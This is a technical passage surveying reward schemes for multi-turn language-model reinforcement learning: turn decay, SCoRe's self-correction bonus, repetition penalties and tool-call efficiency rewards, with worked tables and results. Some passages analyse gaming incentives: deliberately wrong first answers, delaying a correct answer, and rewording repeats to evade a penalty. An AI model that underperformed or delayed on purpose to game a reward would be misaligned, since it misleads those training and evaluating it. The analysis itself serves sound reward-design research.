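Baronio and colleagues first tried two simpler rules. The first gave each turn only its own score, so it didn't reward poor early kernels that led to good ones. The second gave every turn the best score of the run, regardless of what that turn had contributed. They settled on combining a turn's own score with the discounted scores of later turns, either by adding them up or by taking the largest. The table shows the four versions they tested, applied to an invented run with a wrong kernel, then a correct one at half the standard speed, then a correct one at one and a half times the standard speed.

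| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the kernel | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Sum, discount 0.4 | 0.61 | 1.52 | 1.8 |
| Sum, discount 0.8 | 1.79 | 2.24 | 1.8 |
| Maximum, discount 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Maximum, discount 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.44 | 1.8 |

The sum with a discount of 0.4 improved most over eight turns, even though its speed and correctness were lower on the first turn. The maximum with a discount of 0.8 did better when there were fewer turns. A sum may need a low discount because, as the table shows, at 0.8 the slow second kernel gets more credit than the fast third one, since it also gets credit for the third. Baronio and colleagues compute advantages by comparing the rewards of all turns on a task, so this could push the model towards mediocre early kernels. This explanation is a guess, and they note that limited computing power kept them from running more thorough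 comparisons.

They trained the final model with the 0.4 sum, using 16 four-turn rollouts per task, and tested it on 100 new tasks with 16 eight-turn rollouts each. The table compares the final model with the same base model before any of this training and after single-turn training. Speeds are relative to PyTorch, and unsolved tasks count as zero.

| Model | Tasks solved in at least one of 16 rollouts | Speed, best of 16 | Speed, average rollout |
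|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn training | 82% | 1.10× | 0.40× |
| Single-turn training | 82% | 0.85× | 0.35× |
| Before training | 56% | 0.53× | 0.08× |

The model trained on multiple turns did not solve more tasks, but its best kernels were faster. This advantage depended on having several turns available. When Baronio and colleagues replaced the 16 rollouts of eight turns with 128 separate single attempts, the model trained on single turns produced slightly faster kernels, at 0.70× against 0.65×. These figures cannot isolate the effect of the discount, because the two models also differed in whether they saw feedback during training and in how many kernels they wrote for each task per update (64 against 16).

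Other kernel-writing projects discount rewards by the number of turns since the start of the episode. *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds up the scores of three turns with weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36. A kernel that first works on the third turn counts for about a third of what it would have on the first, much as in turn decay. Each kernel can also get partial credit for compiling, so a run with no correct kernel may still receive some reward.

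### Paying for improvement

All these schemes give at least as much reward for a correct first answer as for a wrong answer followed by a correct one. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method, SCoRe, with a bonus that can reverse this. SCoRe gives a model two attempts at every problem. After the first, the model is told that there might be an error and asked for a corrected solution, but it isn't told whether its first answer was right. It can therefore change a correct answer to a wrong one as well as fix a wrong one.

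When they used ordinary reinforcement learning on this task, both attempts became more accurate but the gap between them did not grow. The model learned to give the best first answer it could and then leave it alone. On the training problems that strategy can earn as much as real self-correction, so the reward gave the model no reason to learn to correct itself. To change this, Kumar and colleagues add a bonus to the second attempt,

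α · (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2 the totals are as follows.

| First attempt | Second attempt | r₁ + r₂ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +2 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For any α above 1, a model that could solve the problem straight away would earn more by first giving a wrong answer on purpose. Exponential turn decay has the opposite effect, since it gives 0.5 for a correct first answer and 0.25 for a correct second one.

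The bonus resembles a difference of potentials, with α · r as the potential after each attempt, but it covers only the step between the two attempts. If the first attempt also received a bonus of α · r₁, the r₁ terms in the two bonuses would cancel, leaving a total reward of r₁ + r₂ + α · r₂. Getting the first answer wrong would then never increase the total.

Kumar and colleagues' results show no clear sign that the model failed on purpose. On 500 mathematics problems, SCoRe scored 60.0% on the first attempt both with and without the bonus. Its second-attempt score was 62.6% without the bonus and 64.4% with it. On HumanEval, a programming test, SCoRe's first attempts were slightly less accurate than the untrained model's (52.4% against 53.7%), but the difference is only two of the test's 164 problems.

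## How does a penalty on repeated answers work?

Turn decay gives every failed episode a reward of zero, whether the model tried five answers or gave one answer five times. A repetition penalty separates these two episodes. Liu and colleagues count the effective answers, meaning those the model has not already given in the same episode, and subtract

penalty = λ · (1 − E/T)

where E is the number of effective answers, T is the number of turns the episode lasted, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The part in brackets is the share of turns spent on repeats. The first answer is always effective, so the penalty never reaches λ itself. Its maximum is 0.8λ over five turns and 0.9λ over ten.

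The training program computes the penalty once, when the episode ends, and subtracts it from the reward whether the episode succeeds or fails. With exponential decay, the reward is 0.5ⁿ − λ(1 − E/T) for a success on turn n and −λ(1 − E/T) for a failure. Liu and colleagues also subtract a small amount, η, for every turn with a malformed or missing answer. They don't report the values of λ or η. In the table below, letters stand for different wrong answers.

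| Episode | Answers | E | T | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on turn 1 | correct | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success on turn 3 after one repeat | a, a, correct | 2 | 3 | 0.125 − 0.33λ |
| Success on turn 5 after four identical failures | a, a, a, a, correct | 2 | 5 | 0.03125 − 0.6λ |
| Five different failures | a, b, c, d, e | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Five identical failures | a, a, a, a, a | 1 | 5 | −0.8λ |

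The repetition penalty never reduces the reward for a success on the second turn, because the correct answer cannot match the wrong one before it. It can affect successes only from the third turn onward, when two or more earlier wrong answers may match each other.

The penalty matters most on problems where every rollout fails, because without it the rewards would all be equal and GRPO would have no training signal. Suppose four five-turn rollouts fail with 1, 1, 2 and 5 effective answers. Their rewards are −0.8λ, −0.8λ, −0.6λ and 0, which gives advantages of −0.76, −0.76, −0.15 and +1.68. Training favours the rollout that kept changing its answer. λ cancels out when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group like this a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one.

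### When a late success earns less than a failure

A success on turn five after four identical failures earns 0.03125 − 0.6λ. If λ is above about 0.052, this reward is negative. Five different wrong answers earn zero, so an episode that solved the problem then scores lower than one that never did.

With λ = 0.1, the late success gets a reward of −0.029. If a GRPO group contains this episode and three failures with five different answers each, the only correct episode has an advantage of −1.73 and each failure has +0.58. The update makes the correct answer less likely, along with the repeated wrong ones.

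This happens largely because the exponential schedule decays so steeply that even a small penalty outweighs the reward for a success on turn five. Under the linear schedule, λ would have to exceed 0.33 to reverse the order of these two episodes, and under a constant reward it would have to exceed 1.67. Allowing more turns makes the problem worse. With ten turns and exponential decay, a success after nine identical failures scores below zero once λ exceeds 0.0012.

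These thresholds hold if a success on the first turn earns 0.5. But in two episodes that Liu and colleagues print, a success on the third turn earns 0.25, while the formula in their experiments gives 0.125. The program may have counted turns from zero. If so, every success earns twice as much, and the five-turn threshold rises to about 0.104.

The reversed ranking is less harmful under PPO, which Liu and colleagues used. After four identical failures, a correct answer on the fifth turn is worth 0.031 − 0.6λ, a new wrong answer −0.6λ and another repeat −0.8λ, so the correct answer is still the best choice for any λ. A value function that has learned to account for the earlier repeats would give the final turn a positive advantage and the turns that repeated an answer a negative one.

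Dividing by T creates a second problem, which even an accurate value function would not remove. Each new wrong answer lowers the share of repeats, which reduces the penalty for earlier repeats. After three identical failures, a correct answer on turn four gives a reward of 0.0625 − 0.5λ. A new wrong answer on turn four followed by the correct one on turn five gives 0.031 − 0.4λ, which is more if λ is above 0.31. With λ that high, a model that had found the answer would get more reward by delaying it for a turn. Subtracting a fixed amount for each repeat, regardless of episode length, would remove this incentive.

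### Keeping successes above failures

Several changes to the formula keep a late success from scoring lower than a failure, but some also remove the penalty from failed episodes, where it is most useful. The table compares these changes at λ = 0.1.

| Version | Five identical failures | Five different failures | Success on turn 3 after one repeat | Success on turn 5 after four identical failures |
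|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract from every episode | −0.080 | 0 | 0.092 | −0.029 |
| Subtract from failures only | −0.080 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Subtract, but take at most half of a success's reward | −0.080 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.016 |
| Multiply the reward by 1 − λ(1 − E/T) | 0 | 0 | 0.121 | 0.029 |
| Subtract, then raise any negative total to zero | 0 | 0 | 0.092 | 0 |

Applying the penalty by multiplication keeps the reward for every success positive as long as λ is below 1. But a failure's reward of zero stays zero, so five identical failures again earn the same as five different ones. A floor at zero has the same drawback, and it also gives the late success the same reward as a failure.

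Applying the penalty only to failures looks like the best of these options. Every success then gets a reward above zero, every failure gets zero or less, and holding back a correct answer never increases the reward. Turn decay still discourages repeats in episodes the model goes on to solve, because each wasted turn lowers the final reward. Answering a, then a again, then correctly gives a reward of 0.125, while skipping the repeat gives 0.25. A very small λ is another option under GRPO, because its size makes no difference when every rollout fails.

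*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) combines a failures-only penalty with a floor of zero in its reward for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. The exact answer earns 1, and a known near miss, 118, earns 0.6. Any other answer earns partial credit from a model that grades the working. A response loses 0.3 if the grading model labels its reasoning circular and its final answer is not exactly right. The floor is less of a problem here than it would be in the table, because partial credit leaves a reward that the penalty can reduce. A near miss with circular reasoning earns 0.3 instead of 0.6. But a circular response with only 0.2 of partial credit drops to zero, and further faults cannot lower its reward.

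Other projects penalise repeated text instead of repeated answers. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) uses the same fraction as Liu and colleagues, one minus unique items divided by total items, but counts short runs of words within a response. The penalty applies only above a threshold, so ordinary repetition is not penalised. *Perceive, Interact, Reason* (2026), which trains models that use tools to answer questions about images, subtracts 1.5 if a sentence appears at least ten times in a two-turn episode. The penalty shrinks as the number of turns grows, to 0.6 for five turns, because longer episodes naturally contain more repeated sentences. Neither rule would detect a model that gave the answer 53 five times in five different wordings.

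### A charge for every repeated observation

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of a repetition penalty in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*. They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as finding a mug, cooling it and putting it away. At each step, the model types a command and the game replies with a description, for up to 50 steps per episode. They subtracted 1/40 of the reward for success for each step whose reply had already appeared in the episode. A solved task would need more than 40 repeats to rank below a failed one, which will almost never happen.

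The experiment compared two models, one trained with the penalty and one without. Both were trained for 100 updates with the same settings and random seed, then tested on the same 128 episodes in each kind of scene.

| | Familiar scenes, no penalty | Familiar scenes, penalty | New scenes, no penalty | New scenes, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 39.1% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 52.3% |
| Episodes in which the model found the object it needed | 76.6% | 87.5% | 64.8% | 85.9% |
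| Steps with a repeated reply | 59.3% | 37.0% | 61.8% | 36.6% |

The model trained with the penalty repeated itself less and completed more tasks. Distinct replies increased early in training, before the success rate rose, which fits the explanation that searching more widely led to more completed tasks. Each setting was trained only once, so the results cannot show how much the gap would vary between runs.

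This rule would not work for mathematics problems where the only feedback is "try again". ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens." to every impossible command, so the rule penalises a second impossible command equally whether it is new or a repeat. Dupty and colleagues welcome this because it discourages impossible commands in general. But in training with unary feedback, every wrong answer gets the same reply, so the rule would penalise every failure after the first, including new answers, and amount to a fixed penalty per turn. The program has to compare the answers themselves to encourage new ones.

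Liu and colleagues do compare answers, but they report no run without the penalty. The share of effective answers in their validation tests rose from 80% to over 90% during training, which could partly reflect better accuracy. An episode that ends on the first turn contains one answer and no repeats. If the count includes those episodes, the share would rise as the model solved more problems on the first try, even if it repeated itself just as often after a failure.

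### When do two answers count as the same?

The penalty depends on whether answers are compared as text or by mathematical value. Suppose a model answers a question with 1/2, 0.5, 2/4, 50% and "one half", and all are wrong. Comparing them as text gives five effective answers and no penalty, while comparing them by value gives one effective answer and a penalty of 0.8λ.

Liu and colleagues do not state which rule they used. In the episodes they print for the alphabet puzzle, the model wrote the same value as "X = 2" before reinforcement learning and as "2" after it. The checker rejected "X = 1", which suggests that it may have been comparing text.

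Dupty and colleagues point out that exact matching can miss a repeat but never penalises something new. In ALFWorld it misses few repeats, because the game builds its replies from fixed templates that the model cannot reword. But when the penalty compares the text of the model's own answers, the model can avoid it by rewording an old answer, and training could reinforce that habit.

Looser matching can instead penalise real corrections. If the program treats 0.33 and 1/3 as equal, it penalises a model for correcting a rounding error. The worst case is when the rule for finding repeats differs from the rule for marking answers. If the checker rejects "X = 1" on the second turn and accepts "1" on the third, the model was right to restate its answer, but mathematical comparison would still count it as a repeat and deduct λ/3.

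Using the same rule to compare answers with one another and with the reference avoids this conflict, because anything equivalent to a rejected answer is then also wrong. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, use math_verify for both comparisons. This function treats two answers as the same if they are mathematically equivalent.

If the program counts an unreadable response as a new answer, that response reduces the repetition penalty by λ/5 in a five-turn episode. The deduction for unreadable responses, η, must be larger than λ/5, or the model would earn more for an unreadable response than for a repeat.

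### Penalising repeats across parallel samples

Song and colleagues apply a repetition penalty to single-turn training, where the model never sees its earlier attempts. They sample n responses to the same question and penalise each one according to how many of the others give the same answer:

bᵢ = −(1/n) · (number of other samples with the same answer as sample i)

Suppose five of eight samples answer 53, two answer 48 and one answers 47. Each sample that answers 53 receives −4/8 = −0.5, each that answers 48 receives −1/8 = −0.125, and the one that answers 47 receives 0. The program multiplies these values by a constant c and adds the results to the GRPO advantages.

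On average, a sample's penalty is (n − 1)/n times the collision probability, the chance that two independent samples agree. With eight samples, the average penalty is 0.57 for the earlier peaked distribution, in which one answer has a probability of 0.80, and 0.18 for the flat distribution over five answers. The model can reduce this penalty only by spreading its probability over more answers. By contrast, a penalty within an episode doesn't affect a confident first answer unless the model repeats it after being told that it was wrong. This penalty therefore acts more directly on the tendency to copy a failed attempt from the prompt.

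Penalising agreement between samples also penalises agreement on the right answer. If seven of eight samples are correct, each correct sample has a GRPO advantage of +0.38 and a repetition penalty of −0.75c, where c is the penalty's weight. For c above about 0.5, training would make the correct answer less likely.

Song and colleagues also tried rewarding answers that had rarely appeared during training. If the model has already given answer a to a question N times, the bonus is 1/√N, so an answer seen four times gets a bonus of 0.5 and one seen a hundred times gets 0.1. This is a version of the upper confidence bound (UCB), a standard method for directing a learner towards options it has seldom tried. Counting every answer is practical because the original models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many samples.

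The plain bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it encourages too many returns to wrong answers. In many UCB problems the rewards are random, so a second try can reveal something new, but a wrong mathematics answer stays wrong. They therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for answers seen fewer than four times and negative for those seen more than four times. If every sample in the group is correct, they drop the bonus, because it would otherwise push the model away from the correct answer.

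They also excluded the final answer from the update, so that the bonus changes only the probability of the reasoning before it. Otherwise a model could learn to give an unusual number after the same reasoning. Liu and colleagues do not describe a similar safeguard for their penalty.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on 3,840 harder ones, and tested both models on competition problems. The rarity bonus with a constant subtracted and the penalty on agreement both generally improved Pass@k over ordinary GRPO. The rarity bonus reached the best scores in most settings, while the penalty kept Pass@k higher for large k at the end of training. Replacing the penalty with a reward for being the only sample with a given answer made no meaningful difference. The table shows the average number of distinct answers in eight samples.

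| Method | Questions already solved | Questions not yet solved |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 |
| GRPO with rarity bonus | 2.27 | 4.86 |
| GRPO with penalty on agreement | 2.28 | 5.39 |

The penalty on agreement increased the number of distinct answers by about 12% on unsolved questions and had almost no effect on solved ones, where variety matters less. These are averages over two runs per method, and the difference on unsolved questions is several times the variation between runs.

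Song and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they tested only single-turn benchmarks. They expect exploration to matter even more over several turns, but their results don't show whether a model trained this way would change its answer after "try again". Spreading probability over more answers should at least make the model less likely to repeat an answer by chance. Their methods also require a set of possible answers small enough to count, which rules out most proofs and long programs.

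## How many turns do these rewards save, and at what cost in accuracy?

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct with PPO under each of their three reward schedules. Success rates were similar under all three, but exponential decay reduced the average number of actions (submitted answers) per episode by about 10%. Their tests allowed up to five turns and ten actions per episode, so the number of actions may differ slightly from the number of turns.

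A 10% cut in the average number of turns can mean a larger cut in retries. Suppose a model solves 88 of 100 problems within five turns and uses 200 turns in total. The 12 failures use 60 turns, which turn decay can reduce only if the model starts solving those problems. The first answers to the solved problems use another 88. The remaining 52 turns are retries on the solved problems, so saving 20 turns would remove 38% of them.

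Liu and colleagues attribute the saving to deeper reflection, but the model could also save turns by trying likelier answers first. They don't report the number of tokens per turn, which would help to separate the two explanations because reordering answers requires no extra text. They also report no repeated runs of this comparison, so some or all of the 10% could be ordinary variation between training runs. They trained four other models, with one to seven billion parameters, but report results for the three schedules only on this model.

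### When each turn is a tool call

When a model retries a mathematics problem, it can save turns only by being right sooner. Agents, which are models that call tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code, usually make one call per turn. They can also save turns by dropping calls they don't need, which should not affect their accuracy.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, introduced a reward for this purpose, called OTC-PO. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that depends on m, the number of tool calls. In the PPO version, the factor is

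cos( mπ / (2m + c) )

where c is the largest number of calls allowed. A wrong answer earns zero however few calls the model made.

The GRPO version compares m with n, the fewest calls that any correct rollout has needed on the same question so far. If n is zero, the formula above applies. Otherwise the factor is

sin( mπ / (m + n) )

which is 1 when m equals n. The table shows both versions for a correct answer with a limit of four calls.

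| | 0 calls | 1 call | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, or GRPO with n = 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| GRPO with n = 1 | – | 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with n = 2 | – | – | 1 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

This is much milder than exponential turn decay. The GRPO version also takes nothing off for calls that every correct rollout has needed.

Wang and colleagues compared OTC-PO with two earlier methods that reward only correct answers, Search-R1 for search and ToRL for code. Most questions in Natural Questions are about a single fact, while those in HotpotQA require facts from more than one document. The models tested on AIME could run code.

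| Model | Test | Accuracy, earlier method | Accuracy, OTC-PO | Calls, earlier method | Calls, OTC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO | Natural Questions | 44.9% | 44.6% | 3.28 | 1.04 |
| 7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0% | 38.3% | 3.74 | 1.46 |
| 3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3% | 35.5% | 1.74 | 1.01 |
| 3B, PPO | HotpotQA | 27.9% | 26.0% | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| 7B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 39.9% | 44.4% | 1.70 | 0.99 |
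| 3B, GRPO | Natural Questions | 40.4% | 44.4% | 1.43 | 1.01 |
| 7B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 23.3% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 2.3 | 1.1 |

With PPO, the 7B model made over two-thirds fewer searches on Natural Questions and lost almost no accuracy. The 3B model already searched about half as often, so it had fewer unnecessary searches to cut, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 points. With GRPO, both models searched less and became more accurate. Part of that gain may come from steadier training, because Wang and colleagues found GRPO less stable than PPO and report that OTC-PO substantially delayed GRPO's collapse.

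The losses on AIME 2025 are small. The exam has 30 problems, so a drop from 23.3% to 20.0% is one problem. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model also lost one problem and the 7B model lost none. Over the four tests, the number of correct answers fell from 33 to 30, while the models made at most half as many calls. Chance could easily produce that difference, though accuracy did not improve on any test.

The reward may not be the only cause of the results in the search experiments. Wang and colleagues also changed the search prompt, telling the model to make every search count and to answer directly once it needed no more information. They left the prompt for the code experiments unchanged, so the turns saved there are better evidence of the reward's effect.

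In another experiment, they multiplied the whole reward by 2, which leaves the ranking of the rollouts unchanged. The 7B model's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 44.6% to 35.4%, and its searches rose from 1.04 to 1.57 per question. Multiplying by 3 gave 38.9% accuracy and 1.53 searches. If rescaling the reward can change accuracy by nine points, a gap of three or four points between two training runs is weak evidence about the effect of the efficiency term.

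A model trained with these rewards can also reach similar accuracy by solving a different set of questions. On 6.5% of the questions in Natural Questions, only the 7B model trained with OTC-PO and PPO was correct, and on 6.9% only the Search-R1 model was.

Wang and colleagues summarise their results by "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. For the 1.5B model on AIME 2025, this measure rose by 80% even though the model solved fewer problems. Productivity grows without limit as the number of calls approaches zero, as long as the model still gets something right.

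### Studies in which accuracy rose

Tool calls can fall during training even without a penalty. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about images with visual tools, and calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 with no explicit reward for efficiency. The best evidence that an efficiency reward reduces calls therefore comes from experiments that train the same model with and without it.

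*ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on models that check scientific claims against the tables, charts and figures in papers. The models' tools return one row or column of a table, convert a chart into text, or enlarge part of a figure. The reward includes a factor based on the GRPO version of OTC-PO. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with and without that factor and left the rest of the reward unchanged.

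| | Without the factor | With the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on SciVer | 77.0% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy on MuSciClaims | 73.5% | 78.6% |
| Tool calls per claim | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Average response length in tokens | 2,760 | 1,362 |

The prompt in this test encouraged tool use, which may have made the version without the factor more wasteful than usual.

Fewer calls could improve accuracy because the tools make mistakes. If a model can read a chart correctly by itself, calling a tool only adds a chance of error. Zhou and colleagues point out that a misread table or chart can lead the model to the wrong verdict. When they gave five models the tools without training them in tool use, four became less accurate on SciVer than without tools, and the fifth stayed the same.

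Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, reduce the reward mainly on easy questions. Their method, EAPO, samples 16 rollouts per question and forbids tools in at least two of them, which shows whether the model can manage alone. It measures a question's difficulty d as the share of rollouts that fail, and multiplies a rollout's reward by

d + (1 − d) · exp(−β · extra calls)

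where β sets the strength of the penalty and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any correct rollout. With β = 1, a correct rollout with two extra calls keeps 19% of its reward if 15 of the 16 rollouts succeed, and 89% if only two do.

Chen, Tang and colleagues report average relative improvements over GRPO of 7% to 10% on three models, with 18% to 25% fewer calls. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over nine benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 58.2. That model made fewer calls only on questions that require looking up facts, where the average fell from 2.87 to 2.08. On mathematics, the average rose slightly, from 0.96 to 0.99.

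EAPO also changes how much weight training gives to individual tokens, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A second experiment removes only the efficiency and difficulty factors from the reward. Without them, calls per question on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49, and F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, fell from 54.1 to 51.2. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.6%, although the number of calls barely changed (1.03 with the factors and 1.06 without). The factors' benefit on MATH therefore can't come from making fewer calls. It may be chance or some other effect of the changed reward on training.

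Chen, Tang and colleagues found that a moderate penalty (β) improved accuracy, but a very large one reduced it.

### A budget with room for extra calls

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, show how much can depend on where a penalty starts. They trained four models with GRPO on simulated services such as banking, calendars and travel booking. Part of the reward depends on how many steps of a reference solution the model completes. This encourages unnecessary calls, because each additional call is another chance to match a step. To counter this, they subtract

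0.5 · max(0, m − B) / B

where m is the number of calls and B is a budget equal to the number of calls in the reference solution plus half as many again, rounded up. A task with four reference calls has a budget of six, so the first two extra calls cost nothing. At eight calls the penalty is 0.17, and it enters the total reward with a weight of only 0.15.

Abdelaziz and colleagues state that removing this term lowers scores by a total of about 9 points across three benchmarks, but their detailed results for Qwen3-4B show a different figure.

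| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 | – |
| No efficiency term | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 | about −6 |
| Efficiency term with no room for extra calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 | about −9 |

Removing the efficiency term lowers the score by about 6 points, while keeping it and setting the budget to exactly the number of reference calls lowers the score by 9. On two of the three benchmarks, this strict budget did worse than having no efficiency term. Abdelaziz and colleagues argue that a strict budget penalises legitimate calls for gathering information on complex tasks. For example, an agent that checks an account balance before making a transfer might exceed the budget.

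These differences may still be noise. When Abdelaziz and colleagues used a different language model to generate the training data, Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL Multi-Turn fell by 6.4 points, and they describe the results of that test as within noise. By that standard, the losses of 4.0 and 6.6 points on the same benchmark are not clear effects either. Abdelaziz and colleagues also don't report how many calls each version made, so we can't tell from this experiment how many calls the term saves.

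### Which calls can a model do without?

Skipping a call lowers accuracy by as much as the call would have improved it. Suppose a model would answer correctly 90% of the time with one search. With a limit of four calls, the PPO version of OTC-PO multiplies the reward for a correct answer by 0.87 after one search, so searching earns an average reward of 0.87 × 0.9 = 0.78. Training therefore favours skipping the search whenever the model's chance of answering correctly without it is above 78%.

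If the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly without searching, skipping the search doesn't reduce accuracy. If it has an 80% chance, training still favours skipping the search, and accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. At 50%, training favours searching. If the reward halved with each call, as it does with each turn under exponential decay, training would favour skipping the search at any chance above 45%, and accuracy could fall by nearly half.

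Easy questions allow the largest savings without reducing accuracy. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) cut a 7B model's tool calls by 98% on grade-school mathematics and by 28% on AIME 2024, with no loss of accuracy on either.

In Wang and colleagues' tests on new datasets, cutting searches lowered the same model's accuracy on some questions but not on others. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that a model can often answer from memory, the GRPO version of OTC-PO cut the 7B model's searches from 1.70 to 0.43 per question, and accuracy rose from 57.8% to 59.7%. On 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, the same version cut searches from 2.52 to 0.94, and accuracy fell from 34.0% to 31.1%. The PPO version still made 1.87 searches per question there, down from 4.12, and its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 36.3%. Less than one search per question is probably too few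 for questions that need at least two facts. In *CARE-PO* (2026), too, the model whose calls fell most lost accuracy on tests made up mainly of two-step questions.

When the target is the fewest calls in any correct rollout, a lucky guess can set it too low. If one rollout guesses the answer without searching, OTC-PO takes zero as the ideal number of calls for that question and reduces the reward for every search on it. The risk is greatest when there are few possible answers. Claims in *ToolSciVer* are either supported or refuted, so a blind guess is right about half the time. EAPO reduces this problem because a question that most rollouts fail keeps a high d, so extra calls reduce the reward only slightly, even after a lucky guess.

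### Saving turns is different from saving compute

Fewer turns can still mean more text overall, but each extra turn also adds computation because the model has to process the whole conversation again. Suppose it answers a 200-token question in three turns of 500 tokens each. It writes 1,500 tokens in total, and it reads 200 tokens in the first turn, 700 in the second and 1,200 in the third, which adds up to 2,100. If it wrote the same 1,500 tokens in a single turn, it would read only 200. Storing the processed conversation between turns avoids much of this repeated work.

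In the agent studies, agents used fewer tokens as well as making fewer calls. Wang and colleagues observed shorter responses and faster training, and Chen, Tang and colleagues found that EAPO used fewer tokens than GRPO at test time. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, tokens fell by 51% and calls by 30%. These results may not apply to mathematics problems that a model can retry. An agent that skips an unnecessary search also skips writing the query and reading the results, but a model that has to solve a mathematics problem in fewer attempts may need to write more.

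The number of turns can also differ from the number of calls. An agent that sends three searches at once makes three calls in one turn. Turn decay would encourage this because it uses fewer turns, even though the number of searches stays the same. Abdelaziz and colleagues count calls, so their penalty is the same whether three searches run at once or in sequence, although running them in sequence usually takes longer.

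How much money a call costs depends on the tool. Some services charge for each use, while running a short program on the developer's own machine costs very little. The reward in *ToolSciVer* counts converting a chart into text and enlarging part of a figure as one call each, although the first requires a stronger vision-language model and the second is a simple image operation.

When a person gives the feedback, each extra turn also takes up their time, since they have to read a wrong answer and ask for another. Saving 10% of the turns could be worthwhile for them even if the model writes more. A developer who mainly wants to reduce computation would do better to discount tokens directly, as Ayoub and colleagues do.

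## How can a turn penalty come to punish correct answers, and what prevents it?

Turn decay gives every correct answer a positive reward, but training uses the advantage, which can still be negative. Suppose GRPO samples four correct rollouts for an easy problem, three that answer on the first turn and one on the second. The second-turn answer earns less than the group's average reward, so its advantage is negative.

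| | Rollout 1 | Rollout 2 | Rollout 3 | Rollout 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of the correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward, exponential decay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reward, linear decay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Advantage, either schedule | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

Under exponential decay, the slower success falls 0.19 below the group's mean reward, and the standard deviation is 0.11. Under linear decay, the figures are 0.15 and 0.09. Both give an advantage of −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the penalty. Rewarding a second-turn success with 0.999 instead of 1 would give the same result. Under a constant reward, a wrong rollout grouped with three correct ones would also get −1.73, so GRPO discourages the slower success exactly as strongly as it would a failure. Fang and Sun call this sign reversal. A repetition penalty can also cause it,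 by reducing the reward for a late success below that for a failure.

Turn decay is meant to make quick successes more likely than slow ones, so a negative advantage here isn't wrong in itself. But GRPO applies the −1.73 to every token of the rollout, including the second turn, where the model corrected its mistake. The penalty on the correction should largely even out over many rollouts, but this depends on contrast with episodes that fail again on the second turn, which are rare on a problem that the model almost always solves.

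The strength of the update is harder to defend, because under a constant reward this group would have given the model no training signal. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes the same effect for a discount on reasoning tokens: tiny differences in length between correct answers become full-sized advantages, which diverts training from harder problems. To fix this, the paper subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO also does. The slower success then has an advantage that reflects the size of the penalty but is still negative, at −0.19 under exponential decay and −0.0075 under a schedule that takes off only 1% per turn.

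### When some rollouts fail

A rollout's advantage is negative whenever its reward is below its group's average. Suppose that in a group of four, two rollouts succeed on the first turn, one succeeds on the third and one fails. The two first-turn successes and the failure average two-thirds of a first-turn reward, so the third-turn success needs a larger reward than that to have a positive advantage. Linear decay gives it 60% of a first-turn reward and exponential decay gives it 25%, so its advantage is −0.12 or −0.70. A schedule that cut the reward by 10% each turn would give it 81%, and its advantage would be positive.

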